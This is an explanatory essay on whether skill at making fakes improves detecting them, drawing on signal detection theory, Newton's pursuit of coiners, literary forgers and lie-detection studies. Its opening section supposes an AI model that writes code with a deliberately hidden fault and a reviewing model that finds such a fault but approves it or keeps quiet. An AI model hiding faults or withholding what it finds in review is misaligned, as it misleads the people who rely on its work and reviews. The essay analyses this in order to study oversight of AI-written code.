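# Does skill at making deceptive artifacts make an AI better at detecting them?

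## What the question asks and how an answer can be measured

A deceptive artifact is something made to be mistaken for what it is not, such as a forged will, a fabricated dataset or a computer program with a deliberately hidden fault. Many people assume that skill at making such things carries over to detecting them, so that a good forger would also be good at spotting forgeries. This assumption now matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems produce a great deal of work and also check it.

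Software has gone furthest in this direction. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude writes about 80% of the code that enters the company's codebase, and Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, calls it the "primary creator and reviewer". For Claude Code, the company's programming tool, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at roughly 90%. A team of AI agents reviews nearly every change that anyone proposes there, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Other firms do much the same. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

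Suppose a company has a model that can write code with a hidden fault. When asked, it writes a login check that passes every ordinary test but accepts expired credentials during the last minute before midnight. The company now asks this model to review code that may contain the same sort of fault, written by a similar model, perhaps from the same developer. Should the reviewer's skill at hiding faults help it find one?

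### The transfer argument

One argument for answering yes has four premises. Call it the transfer argument.

1. *Making good fakes requires knowing what gives fakes away.* This fails if the maker gets by on copying or on trial and error: someone who casts a false coin in a mould of a real one need not know what a money-changer looks at.
2. *The maker can use that knowledge when judging.* This fails if the knowledge exists only as a habit of making, as with a forger of signatures who gets the slant right every time and yet cannot see what is wrong with somebody else's attempt.
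3. *The knowledge applies to fakes that others make.* This fails if other makers use other methods, which leave other traces.
4. *The maker reports what it sees.* This fails if the maker gains by keeping quiet, as an art expert does who takes a secret share of the sale.

The argument depends on all four premises. The reviewer in the example may know that tests seldom cover the minute before midnight, and look there, but miss a fault the author placed in the code that handles foreign characters. Or it may find the fault and approve the code anyway. If a premise is false, makers might still detect well for some other reason, for instance because forging banknotes involves years of close attention to real ones.

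### Correlation, cause and an advantage over one's own work

Someone who asks whether good forgers make good detectors could have any of three claims in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

The correlation claim is that agents (people or AI systems) who deceive well also tend to detect deception well. To test it, a researcher scores many agents in both roles and checks whether high scores go together. The causal claim is that learning to produce fakes improves detection. Scores alone cannot establish this, so a researcher has to train some agents in making fakes, give comparable agents the same amount of some other practice, and then compare how well the two groups detect fakes. The type of other practice matters because practice with genuine documents might help just as much. The own-work claim is that a maker detects its own fakes better than an equally able outsider does. To test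 it, a researcher has two equally able judges examine the same set of fakes, which one of them made.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Professional document examiners who have never forged anything may detect forgeries better than any forger, which would push the correlation towards zero or below it, even if a month of forging practice would improve each examiner. A maker may also recognize its own fakes by some private habit but be no better than anyone else at detecting other makers' fakes. The code-review case is hard to classify because the code comes from a model that is similar to the reviewer but not identical. Whether that model's faults count as "fakes that others make" depends on how many habits the two models share.

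The main difficulty in interpreting a correlation between the two skills is that general ability may improve both, even if neither skill improves the other. Someone with a sharp eye, a good memory and plenty of patience will probably be good at both forging and examining, and probably at chess too. Similarly, a larger language model with more training usually beats a smaller one at most tasks, including unrelated ones. If general ability correlates at 0.7 with producing skill and at 0.7 with detecting skill, and nothing else connects the two, they will still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which many researchers would report as an important finding.

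Researchers can reduce the confound from general ability by measuring that ability separately and comparing only agents with similar scores. Some of the confound remains, because IQ tests and benchmarks measure ability imperfectly. Training experiments reduce the confound more effectively, because researchers can compare each agent with itself before and after training.

How much the confound matters depends on how the answer will be used. A company choosing a reviewer from several models can use a correlation between hiding faults and finding them. But if general ability explains the whole correlation, the company might as well pick the most capable model and ignore how well each one hides faults. A company considering *training* its reviewer to hide faults, to make it better at finding them, needs the causal claim to be true.

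### What a maker may know

"Knowledge of fakes" covers several things, and the transfer argument relies mainly on one of them.

Craft knowledge is knowledge of how people make fakes. A forger who has browned paper with tea knows the method and roughly how the result differs from browning by age. Reference knowledge is knowledge of what the genuine thing is like. An archivist who has read several hundred charters from one royal office knows how its clerks abbreviated, and may question a charter with different abbreviations without knowing how it was made. Case knowledge is knowledge that a particular item is fake. A forger has it about a letter he forged himself, and a company has it in a different way if it holds the secret key to a hidden mark in its own products.

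Makers also need some reference knowledge to know what to aim for. But the transfer argument depends on craft knowledge, because a maker has it and an honest expert may lack it.

Case knowledge can distort experiments because a maker who remembers making an item will identify it without fail, and that perfect score is not evidence of skill. In the code example, a reviewer that still has the record of its earlier session can look up where it put the fault. Without that record, it has to find the fault as any other reader would, though sharing the author's habits may help. A fair test of detecting skill must therefore exclude case knowledge, or at least count it separately.

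### Scoring a judge

A judge can catch many fakes just by flagging nearly everything, so counting its correct answers on a set of items is not a reliable measure of detection skill. Psychologists met this problem in studies of hearing and memory, and their solution, signal detection theory, applies to fakes with little change.

Signal detection theory starts with the hit rate, which is the share of fakes that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine items flagged. The theory assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge. Fakes arouse more on average, but a plot of suspicion shows two overlapping bell curves, one for genuine items and one for fakes. The judge flags any item that arouses more suspicion than a set threshold. A wary judge sets the threshold low, which raises both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) stress in *Calculation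 of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to raise hits while lowering false alarms is to reduce the overlap between the curves.

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") expresses how far apart the peaks of the two curves lie, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its midpoint, so z(0.5) = 0; larger proportions give positive values and smaller ones give negative values. A judge with 70% hits and 40% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.78, since z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell fakes from genuine items. At 0.78 the judge has some skill, but the curves for fakes and genuine items still overlap heavily.

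Two other judges could have the same d′ and look quite different:

| Judge | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Correct answers if half the items are fake | Correct answers if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 65% | 70% |
| In between | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 65% | 60% |
| Suspicious | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | 63% | 40% |

All three judges separate fakes from genuine items equally well and differ only in where they put the threshold. Yet a reader going by the last column would rank the trusting judge far above the suspicious one, and a reader going by the hit rates would do the reverse. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, make the same criticism of research on lying, where the percentage of correct answers mixes a judge's skill with a general readiness to believe. This is a serious matter for the transfer argument because a course in forgery might make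 students more suspicious without making them better at telling forgeries from genuine items. Their hit rates would still rise, and the course would appear to have worked.

The simplest measure of skill at making fakes is the share of an agent's fakes that pass as genuine. That share depends on the judge, since a credulous judge passes everything, so makers can be compared only when they face the same judge. Wright and colleagues compute a d′ for the liar, which measures how easily listeners can tell that person's lies from the same person's truths, so a good liar has a low score. This allows for people who look honest whatever they say and people who look shifty even when telling the truth.

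Many detectors, including AI models, give each item a suspicion score and let the user choose the threshold. The usual measure for these detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. If two fakes score 9 and 5 and two genuine items score 7 and 2, the fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for perfect detection. When both bell curves have the same width, d′ converts directly into AUROC, and the judge with a d′ of 0.78 would have an AUROC of about 0.71.

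### When fakes are rare

Neither d′ nor AUROC depends on how common fakes are. The value of an alarm depends on it very much.

Suppose 1% of items are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine items. This detector is much better than the judges in the table (its d′ is about 2.6). Among 1,000 items, it flags 9 of the 10 fakes and 99 of the 990 genuine items, so 9 of its 108 alarms are right, or about 8%. People who overlook how rare fakes are, and expect 90% of the alarms to be right, commit the base-rate fallacy. Lecturers in computer security use the same figures to warn their students about it, as in the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection*.

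Catching all 10 fakes would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, with hits still at 90%, would raise it to nearly half. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through a harsher case, in which a computer installation logs a million records a day and about 20 of them belong to break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be right, a detector that catches all 20 can falsely flag no more than about one innocent record in 100,000. If it flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are right, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore them.

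If most of the code that reaches a reviewer was written honestly, the same arithmetic applies. A reviewer that has learned many ways to hide a fault, and so suspects something in every file, could do more harm than good. The company needs craft knowledge to help the reviewer clear honestly written code as well as catch deceptive code, and it is not obvious that practice at making fakes teaches this.

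### Language models as makers and judges

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, it gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To write, a program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

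The model can use the same probabilities to score text that it did not write. After "all", the model in the example gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities through a whole document gives the probability that the model would have produced exactly that document. The same mechanism therefore both writes text and scores it, which gives the transfer argument some initial appeal for language models. But a high probability means only that the text resembles what the model would write, so a fluent false statement can be more probable than a clumsy true one.

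A model gets its general knowledge from pretraining, in which it predicts the next word in an enormous body of text and a training program adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) after each error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, and researchers can use it to test the causal claim. They can fine-tune one copy of a model on writing code with hidden faults and another on the same amount of ordinary code, then compare how well the two copies detect faults hidden by a third model. Because the copies start out identical, a difference in general ability could explain the result only if the fine-tuning created that difference.

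## Coiners, assayers and literary forgers

Early in 1697 William Chaloner told a House of Commons committee that the Royal Mint needed an officer who understood every part of making coins, plainly meaning himself. He had been a coiner, as counterfeiters were called, since about 1690. The Mint was recalling and recoining all of England's silver money, and counterfeiters hoped to get rich by filling the gaps in the supply (Executed Today, 2009).

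Isaac Newton, who had become Warden of the Mint the previous year, was responsible for prosecuting coiners. His papers include accounts of what Chaloner knew and why Newton would not employ him. The Mint also had a much older test for gold that required no knowledge of how coiners cheated.

### The coiner who wanted to supervise the Mint

Chaloner's printed proposal, *The Defects in the present Constitution of the MINT*, survives and is available online from the Newton Project, which publishes Newton's manuscripts and related documents. Chaloner complained that the Mint divided its work among an assay master, a melter, an engraver and several other tradesmen, none of whom could tell whether the others had done their jobs properly. He proposed that the new officer would supervise them all, test the finished money and report on oath to the Treasury every month.

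Chaloner also proposed two changes to the coins. He argued that a groove in the edge would stop counterfeiters who cast coins in a mould, and that a design in very high relief would stop those who stamped them with a hammer, because only an engine weighing a ton could raise such a design. He gave the committee a sample and suggested that the goldsmiths' and founders' companies report on whether anyone could cast a copy.

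This is a sensible paper, and Chaloner was a skilled coiner. Thomas Levenson, who wrote a book about the case, told Executed Today that no coiner was "more technically skilled or ambitious". According to Newton's summary of the evidence, *Chaloner's Case* (Newton Project), Chaloner learned the trade from two coiners named Coffee and Grosvener, got his first dies (engraved stamps) from an engraver named Taylor, struck 17,000 false French pistoles in gilded silver, and later made dies himself. A Mrs Labree, who had seen gold coins from his press in Chiswick, said that they held "touch & weight", meaning that they weighed enough and left the right streak on a touchstone. She also called his dies very fine. This evidence is limited because Newton was the prosecutor and his summary rests largely on the confessions of other coiners. Three other witnesses said nothing about the quality of the work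 except that they had heard Chaloner praise it.

In *Newton's response to Chaloner petition to Parliament*, Newton accused Chaloner of disparaging the Mint's workmen so that Parliament would make him their supervisor. Newton alleged that Chaloner would then supply an accomplice, Thomas Holloway, with tools from the Tower and counterfeit his own improved coins by a method he had concealed from the committee. According to *Chaloner's Case*, he cast his blanks (the plain discs that a coiner stamps), which "being soft would easily rise". This presumably means that the metal would fill a high design without the one-ton engine. If so, the reform he was urging on Parliament would have stopped other counterfeiters but not him.

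The transfer argument fails here at its fourth premise, that the maker reports what it sees. Chaloner reported a good deal, and much of it may have been true, but he withheld the one method he meant to use.

Chaloner denied everything, and said in his petition that the Mint had paid people to lure him into coining and had kept him in irons for seven weeks. Newton's first case against him collapsed. According to Newton, the principal witness fled to Scotland, the indictment was faulty, and two other witnesses changed sides. A later prosecution succeeded, and Chaloner was hanged in March 1699.

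Newton used Chaloner's advice without trusting him. The committee ordered Newton to have an edging tool prepared so that Chaloner could groove some coins. Newton, citing his oath of office, refused to take Chaloner to the Mint's workmen and asked him for written or spoken directions instead. When Chaloner would not give any, Newton had the workmen groove some half-crowns, shillings and sixpences without him and brought those to the committee.

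Nobody seems to have tested whether Chaloner could tell false coins from real ones. He was an expert on making them and had ideas about preventing them, but detecting them is not quite the same skill. He did have a reputation for detecting crimes, though Newton thought that the only plots he exposed were "of his own contriving". He once persuaded some printers to produce 40 copies of a treasonable declaration, informed on them, and boasted of a £1,000 reward from the King. He relied on case knowledge, since he could identify the crime because he had arranged it.

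### Newton's informers

Newton nonetheless depended on coiners for information. The margins of *Chaloner's Case* name the source for nearly every paragraph. These sources include Taylor, who made dies; the Holloways, who used them; and a man named Peers, who had cast false shillings.

What these people supplied was mostly case knowledge. They had seen dies in Chaloner's hands or received his coins, and Elizabeth Holloway could tell which pair of stamps had struck certain crowns. Some supplied craft knowledge as well. Thomas Holloway and another of Chaloner's pupils, Hanwell, each described to Newton how two brass plates served as a mould for blanks. Newton did not have to take either man's word for it, because Chaloner himself admitted what the plates were for. (He claimed that he had sent them out for filing only to see how good a workman Peers was.)

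The plates also provide the only example in these papers of a coiner recognising another coiner's work. A coiner named Gravener saw them in a third man's hands and said at once that they were for casting blanks. When Chaloner heard of it, he said "Let Gravener find out that if he can", and Gravener soon taught the method to Peers. This is weak evidence for the transfer argument, because Gravener recognised a tool rather than a coin. He was also probably the Grosvener who had taught Chaloner, and so shared the habits of the maker whose work he identified.

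Newton's expenses partly show how he ran his informers. The Newton Project's *An Accompt of monies received by Isaac Newton* lists £5 for a suit of clothes so that Humfrey Hall could mix with a gang of coiners, and £6 10s. to an engraver named Taylor, quite possibly the same Taylor, for exposing several gangs. One of the King's messengers bought counterfeit money to trace its sellers. Iliffe (2021), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, adds that Newton took a keen interest in using coiners' allies and spouses. But most of the £627 in the accounts went on a clerk's salary, messengers, travel and legal costs. Newton paid for leads and testimony, and nothing in the accounts suggests that he paid a coiner to judge coins.

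In a letter to the Treasury from about the summer of 1696 (Newton and the Mint, *An account of the vicissitudes of pursuing coinage offenders*), Newton complained that a new reward of £40 per conviction had made juries unwilling to believe his witnesses. Their distrust was reasonable, because the reward gave informers a reason to accuse innocent people as well as guilty ones. Newton asked the Treasury to relieve him of the work of pursuing coiners. Chaloner, meanwhile, recommended a fellow coiner to him as a good person to catch coiners, hoping to use the man as a spy on Newton.

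### A test that ignores the method

An assayer did not need such people for his job, which was to find out how much precious metal an object contained. Newton describes the procedure for gold in two memoranda, and it went roughly as follows.

1. The assayer cuts a small piece from the coin or ingot and weighs it.
2. He adds silver in a fixed proportion and melts the piece with lead in a cupel, a shallow cup usually made of bone ash. In the heat the lead oxidises, and the cup absorbs it along with the copper and other base metals. A bead of gold and silver remains.
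3. He hammers the bead thin and heats it in nitric acid twice, using stronger acid the second time. The acid dissolves the silver and leaves the gold. (This is why he added silver earlier: acid cannot reach a little silver locked inside a lot of gold.)
4. He weighs the gold that remains and compares it with the original piece.

English law required gold coin to be 22 carats fine, or 22 parts gold in 24, so a sample weighing 24 units before the assay should weigh 22 after it. A sample from one of Chaloner's gilded silver guineas would have left almost nothing.

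The assayer would reach that result without knowing whether Chaloner had gilded the coin, plated it or mixed cheap metal through it. All these methods save the coiner money by using less gold, and the assay measures how much gold the coin contains. The assayer needs reference knowledge of the standard and skill with furnace and acid, but he doesn't need craft knowledge of debasement.

An assayer does need an honest craft, however. In a memorandum published by the Newton Project, *Of the assaying of Gold and Silver, the making of indented Triall-pieces*, Newton calls assaying and refining "operations of the same kind", because the assayer does to a scrap of metal what a refiner does to a large batch, only more carefully. Practice at making pure gold therefore prepared a man to judge gold. He also had to be trustworthy. The title of Kilburn-Toppin (2019), *A place of great trust to be supplied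 by men of skill*, comes from a phrase of the period that continues "and integrity". Chaloner could have met the requirement for skill, but not the one for integrity.

A forged coin with the full amount of gold would pass an assay, because the assay detects debasement, not unauthorised coining. Mrs Labree's evidence leaves open whether the Chiswick coins were of this kind, because the touchstone samples only the surface and Newton thought it "not to be depended upon alone". The assay also destroys what it tests, so assayers can test only a sample of coins. A cheat who could influence the choice of sample could keep debased coins from being tested.

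### The Trial of the Pyx

England had been dealing with the sampling problem since the twelfth century. The Trial of the Pyx, named after the chest that holds the sample coins, checks the Mint itself, whose master could profit by making coins slightly too light or with too little gold. *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (Stigler, 1996) traces the trial to about 1150 and quotes a description from 1280 in which officials mix the coins thoroughly on a table, then one of them takes handfuls from the middle of the heap. By Newton's time, the Mint set aside one coin for every 15 pounds of gold (Kean, *How To Be Smarter Than Isaac Newton*).

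The trial kept the maker, the judges and the standard apart. The Mint struck the coins, but the Goldsmiths' Company nominated the jury, and the Treasury kept the trial plates, pieces of gold and silver of supposedly exact fineness that the jury compared with the coins. The goldsmiths no doubt knew some ways to cheat with gold, but they didn't need that knowledge to reach a verdict, because they could find out whether coins were short of gold without working out how the Mint had made them so.

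The arrangement has lasted. The Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Trial of the Pyx* describes an annual trial in which officials bring more than 50,000 coins, one from every batch, and jurors select some for testing. The E-Sylum, a newsletter for coin collectors, reported that the verdict still relied on older methods such as the fire assay because X-ray methods were not yet accurate enough.

The trial nevertheless contained a mathematical mistake for several centuries. The Mint's contract allowed a small margin of error, called the remedy. Jurors weighed the coins together, and the authorities set the margin for the whole pile by multiplying the margin for one coin by the number of coins. But random errors partly cancel, so the total error in a pile of *n* coins grows only with √*n*. Suppose a coin should weigh 100 grains, give or take 1. For 100 coins, the old rule allowed an error of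 100 grains, whereas chance would typically produce about 10. A master who knew the threshold could make every coin half a grain light, leaving the pile 50 grains short, and still pass without having to defeat the assay or the scales. Stigler reports limited evidence that masters of the Mint gradually discovered this and took advantage of it.

### The disputed plate of 1710

Newton became Master of the Mint at the end of 1699, so the trial then tested his own coins. On 21 August 1710 the jury found his gold a quarter of a carat grain below the standard. (A carat grain is a quarter of a carat, and the shortfall was about 0.26% of the metal's weight.) Iliffe puts the shortfall lower, at about one part in a thousand, and recounts that Newton and others complained so loudly that they had to leave the building.

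Cook (2024), in *The Trial of Pyx*, a Bank of England blog post, calls Newton the last Master to be sanctioned. But the Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry* for his memorandum on the trial says that the shortfall was within the remedy and that the coins passed. The figures support the entry, since Newton and the Mint's *Result of pyx trial held 29 August 1716* gives the remedy in Newton's contract as 40 ordinary grains in the pound, or about 0.69%.

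Newton blamed the new gold plate that the jury had compared his coins with, which John Cartlich had made in 1707 when the English and Scottish mints merged. After carrying out his own assays, Newton concluded that the coins met the legal standard and that the plate contained too much gold. He attributed the error to a common belief among assayers that gold could not assay finer than 24 carats, which led them to report any finer gold as 24. *Report of Sir Isaac Newton to the Lords Commissioners* says that refining could in fact take gold almost half a grain beyond that point. Mixing such gold with the usual amount of alloy would produce a plate that was too fine by about the amount Newton measured.

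The jury at the next recorded test, in August 1713, disagreed with him. The Newton Project's transcript of the result shows that the jurors assayed the gold plates of 1660, 1688 and 1707 and declared all three standard.

| Plate | Gold content by Newton's figures | Finding of the 1713 jury |
|---|---|---|
| 1660 | 91.67% (standard) | Standard |
| 1688 | 91.84% | Standard |
| 1707 | 92.10% | Standard |

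Newton estimated that a single assay was seldom wrong by more than a quarter of a grain, or 0.26%. An error of that size could hide the excess in the 1688 plate, but not the 0.43% excess he found in the 1707 plate. Both sides had a stake in the result, because Newton had made the coins and the Goldsmiths' Company, which chose the jurors, had produced the plate. The Royal Mint now says Newton was right. He also prevailed at the time, since the Newton Project records that his 1718 contract brought back the older plates.

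If he was right, the jury went wrong because its reference knowledge was faulty. A jury that compares honest coins with a plate containing too much gold will find the coins debased, however carefully it weighs and melts them. More skill at cheating would not have helped the jurors notice the error. A second test could help, and Newton pointed out that an assay against the assayer's own weights, without the plate, would expose any error in the plate. The remedy, despite its mathematical faults, was also wide enough that a small error of this kind would not condemn the Master.

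### Forgers and critics

Documents have no equivalent of the fire assay. A scholar who doubts an old charter has to argue from its language, handwriting, contents and history, and a forger's knowledge might seem more useful for this than for testing coins.

The historian Anthony Grafton argues in *Forgers and Critics* (1990) that forgery and textual criticism pushed each other to develop better techniques. He has called the forger the critic's "criminal sibling", a phrase quoted in a Biblical Archaeology Society article on forgeries. In Grafton's account, a forger has to imagine both how a text would have looked when new and how it should look after centuries of supposed neglect. He usually gives himself away by an anachronism, because the habits of his own time get into the work. As critics learned to spot anachronisms, forgers had to learn more history, and critics then had to learn more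 to catch them.

Some people both made forgeries and exposed them. Erasmus of Rotterdam, the leading Latin scholar of the early sixteenth century, showed that a famous exchange of letters between Seneca and St Paul was spurious. He also published a treatise on martyrdom as the work of St Cyprian, a third-century bishop, and Grafton argues that Erasmus wrote it himself. But the dates fit the transfer argument poorly. Erasmus attacked the letters in his Seneca edition of 1529 and the treatise appeared the following year, so forging it can hardly have taught him to expose them. His command of ancient Latin and Christian literature, which is reference knowledge, more probably helped him do both.

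Annius of Viterbo, a Dominican friar, is a better example of a forger with a theory of detection. In 1498 he published a collection of forged histories, which he presented as lost works by ancient writers including the Babylonian Berosus and the Egyptian Manetho. They portrayed his home town as the heir to a civilisation older than that of Greece. Annius also revived ancient rules for telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and later critics took an interest in these. One rule was to prefer records that priests had kept with public authority to the opinions of private writers. Berosus and Manetho had both been priests, so Annius, like Chaloner with his high-relief coins, was recommending a test that his own forgeries would pass.

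Other critics did not need to forge anything to detect forgeries. Lorenzo Valla exposed the most famous forgery of the Middle Ages, a deed in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave much of his empire to the pope, by showing that its Latin belonged to a later age. His case is consistent with Grafton's thesis, which is about forgers and critics as professions rather than the skills of one person. Critics as a group may learn a great deal by studying forgeries, but that is little evidence of whether a critic would improve by making one.

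Honest critics could also fail even when they were skilled. Grafton follows three of them, from the ancient philosopher Porphyry to the German philologist Richard Reitzenstein, and finds that all were much less exacting with texts that agreed with what they already believed. Jean Mabillon, the French monk who laid down rules for judging charters in the seventeenth century, feared the opposite error, that excessive suspicion would discredit genuine documents, which monasteries and noble families relied on for their rights.

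Mabillon's worry is interesting because, by Grafton's count, perhaps half of the legal documents from Merovingian France (roughly the fifth to eighth centuries) are fakes. If a detector flagged 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine items, 90% of the Merovingian documents it flagged would be fake, compared with about 8% in a collection where only one item in a hundred is fake. Suspicion would be justified far more often in a Merovingian archive than in most others, but the detector would still flag one genuine charter in ten.

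### What the famous cases can prove

Erasmus and Annius are memorable partly because they are unusual. Suppose that history contained 200 literary forgers and 5,000 honest scholars of equal learning, and that 2% of each group exposed an important fake. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones. Forging would make no difference to a scholar's chance of exposing a fake. Yet four forgers would still have exposed one, and their stories would be worth telling. Few people would write about the 196 forgers who exposed nothing, or think of the 100 honest detectors as evidence on the question.

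The sample also includes only forgers whose work was eventually exposed, because historians can't name the others. The best forgers may never have been caught, in which case their ability to detect forgeries is unknown.

Some of the stories may also be untrue. The best-known modern example is Frank Abagnale, the hero of the film *Catch Me If You Can*. He says that he passed more than $2 million in bad cheques as a teenager while posing as a pilot, a doctor and a lawyer, and that the FBI later got him out of prison to work for it. WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?* reports that the writer Alan Logan obtained public records showing that Abagnale spent most of those years in prison. Two newspaper reporters had already found serious problems with the story in 1978, when a Pan Am spokesman told one of them that the $2.5 million fraud Abagnale described against the airline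 had never happened.

The evidence for the second half of the story, in which the forger becomes a detector, is no stronger. Logan accepts that Abagnale has given guest lectures at the FBI's academy, but says that nobody from the FBI has ever stated publicly what he did for it. Abagnale stands by his account and told WHYY that Logan's book was not worthy of comment. If Logan is right, the fact that Abagnale has persuaded so many people is some evidence that he is skilled at deceiving, but not that he can spot a bad cheque.

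A fairer historical test would start with a list of forgers compiled without regard to what they did afterwards. Newton's files on the London coiners come close to being such a list. The test would then measure whether the coiners could tell false guineas from real ones better than goldsmiths who had never struck a false coin. There is no sign that Newton or anybody else asked the coiners to try.

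## Are people who lie well good at spotting lies?

Psychologists have tested whether people who lie well are also good at spotting lies, a kind of test that Newton's coiners never took. They can use ordinary people as subjects, because nearly everyone has some practice at both telling lies and listening to them.

Most people are poor at detecting lies. In a 2006 review covering nearly 24,500 judgments, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wright and colleagues reported in a 2013 review that judges typically recognise about 65% of truths but only 40% of lies, probably because most people tend to believe what they hear. These rounded figures give a d′ of about 0.13, compared with 0.78 for the three imaginary judges in the first section. DePaulo and others had earlier examined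 158 possible cues to lying, and even those that predicted it, such as vocal pitch, did so only weakly.

### Do some people detect lies better than others?

Good liars can be good detectors only if some people detect lies better than others, and psychologists disagree about whether anyone does. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported a few "wizards" who caught liars far more often than expected by chance. Bond and DePaulo then pooled 247 samples, with 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers, and found almost no evidence that some people are consistently better at it.

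*It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises that analysis. Much of it concerns reliability, the extent to which someone who scores well on some items also scores well on others. Reliability runs from 0, when scores are pure noise, to 1, and researchers usually want about 0.7. One estimate of reliability was 0.22 for the judges' accuracy and 0.70 for how often judges read a given speaker correctly. Judges who were good at recognising lies were no better than others at recognising truths (r = −0.09).

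Law and colleagues then ran two studies. In the first, 123 English speakers judged 12 recordings of people speaking German, to test whether differences between judges would emerge when none of them could understand the words. In the second, 117 German speakers judged recordings, and the analysis used only the 18 that all of them had judged. The reliability of the judges' accuracy was 0.15 in the first study and 0.03 in the second, while the figures for the speakers were 0.94 and 0.97.

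Part of this gap comes from the design. Each speaker's score drew on more than a hundred judges, but each judge's score drew on only 12 or 18 recordings, and scores become more reliable with more ratings. The standard correction estimates that the speakers' reliability would still be about 0.83 if only 18 German judges had rated each speaker, far above 0.03. A more serious limitation is that nearly every speaker in the first study either only lied or only told the truth. A speaker who looked honest would therefore seem easy to read if she told the truth and hard to read if she lied. The studies indicate that the outcome depends more on the speaker than on the judge, but they can't separate skill at lying from looking honest.

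Low reliability also limits how strongly detecting skill can correlate with anything else. The correlation between two scores should not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, a typical study would therefore find a correlation of only about √(0.22 × 0.70) = 0.39, even if the best liars and the best detectors were the same people. The limit is higher in studies where each judge hears more statements.

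### A lying game

Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, suspected that the usual experiments hid differences between judges, because in most of them judges watch or read recorded statements and never meet the speaker. They also noticed that nobody had properly tested the popular belief that skilled deceivers are good at catching others, and gave Frank Abagnale as a modern example. They proposed that a single "deception-general" ability might underlie both lying and detecting lies, and designed a game to look for it.

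They recruited 51 adults and seated them in circles of strangers, nine groups of five and one of six. The game worked as follows.

1. Each player agreed or disagreed with ten statements, such as "Smoking should be banned in all public places". These answers served as the record of what the player really thought.
2. On each turn, one player picked up a card that named a topic and gave an instruction to lie or tell the truth. The player then argued for a true or false opinion for about 20 seconds.
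3. Everyone else in the group marked the opinion as true or false.
4. Each player spoke 10 or 20 times and lied on half of the turns. There was a £50 prize for the most credible player and another for the most accurate judge.

The players judged 54.1% of statements correctly, almost exactly the usual accuracy. Unlike most judges, they leaned towards suspicion, presumably because a game about lying makes people wary, and they recognised a larger share of lies (57.1%) than of truths (51.1%).

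Each player received one d′ score for detecting lies and another for lying, where a lower lying score means a better liar. The two scores correlated at r = −0.348, so better liars tended to be better detectors.

The two skills shared about 12% of their variance (the square of the correlation). If both skills follow bell curves, someone in the better half of liars would have about a 61% chance of being in the better half of detectors, compared with 50% if the skills were unrelated. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 51 players. The 95% interval for the size of the correlation runs from about 0.08 (almost no link) to 0.57 (a strong link).

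Wright and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two skills were unrelated. That figure matches a one-tailed test, which counts only correlations in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which counts both directions, gives about 0.012. Both values are below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

These calculations assume 51 unconnected people, but the players judged one another in groups, and the paper reports a plain correlation with no adjustment for this. A terrible liar raises the detecting scores of everyone else in her group but not her own, because she never judges herself. Within a group, this alone would make bad liars look like bad detectors. Differences between groups have the opposite effect, because a group full of terrible liars will have bad lying scores and good detecting scores. The experimenters assigned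 players at random, so the two effects should cancel on average, and the grouping does not necessarily inflate the correlation. But one unusual player affects the scores of the whole group, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the interval suggests.

General intelligence does not seem to explain the link, but the evidence is thin. Only 31 of the players took an IQ test, and IQ correlated with each skill at less than 0.184. If both correlations were 0.184, IQ would account for only 0.184 × 0.184, or about 0.03, of the 0.348 correlation between the two skills. With only 31 people, however, the true correlations could be as high as 0.5, and IQ would then account for 0.25, most of the link. Scores on questionnaires about empathy and awareness of one's own emotions did not predict either skill.

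### Attempts to repeat the result

Two older studies, from 1979 and 1986, had found no reliable relationship between lying well and detecting lies, although the 1986 study came close to finding one. Neither allowed liars and judges to interact. In 2015, Wright, Berry and colleagues repeated the game with 75 new players in groups of five, using tablets instead of cards (*Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*). Better liars were again better at detecting lies, and the relationship was stronger than before (r = −0.471).

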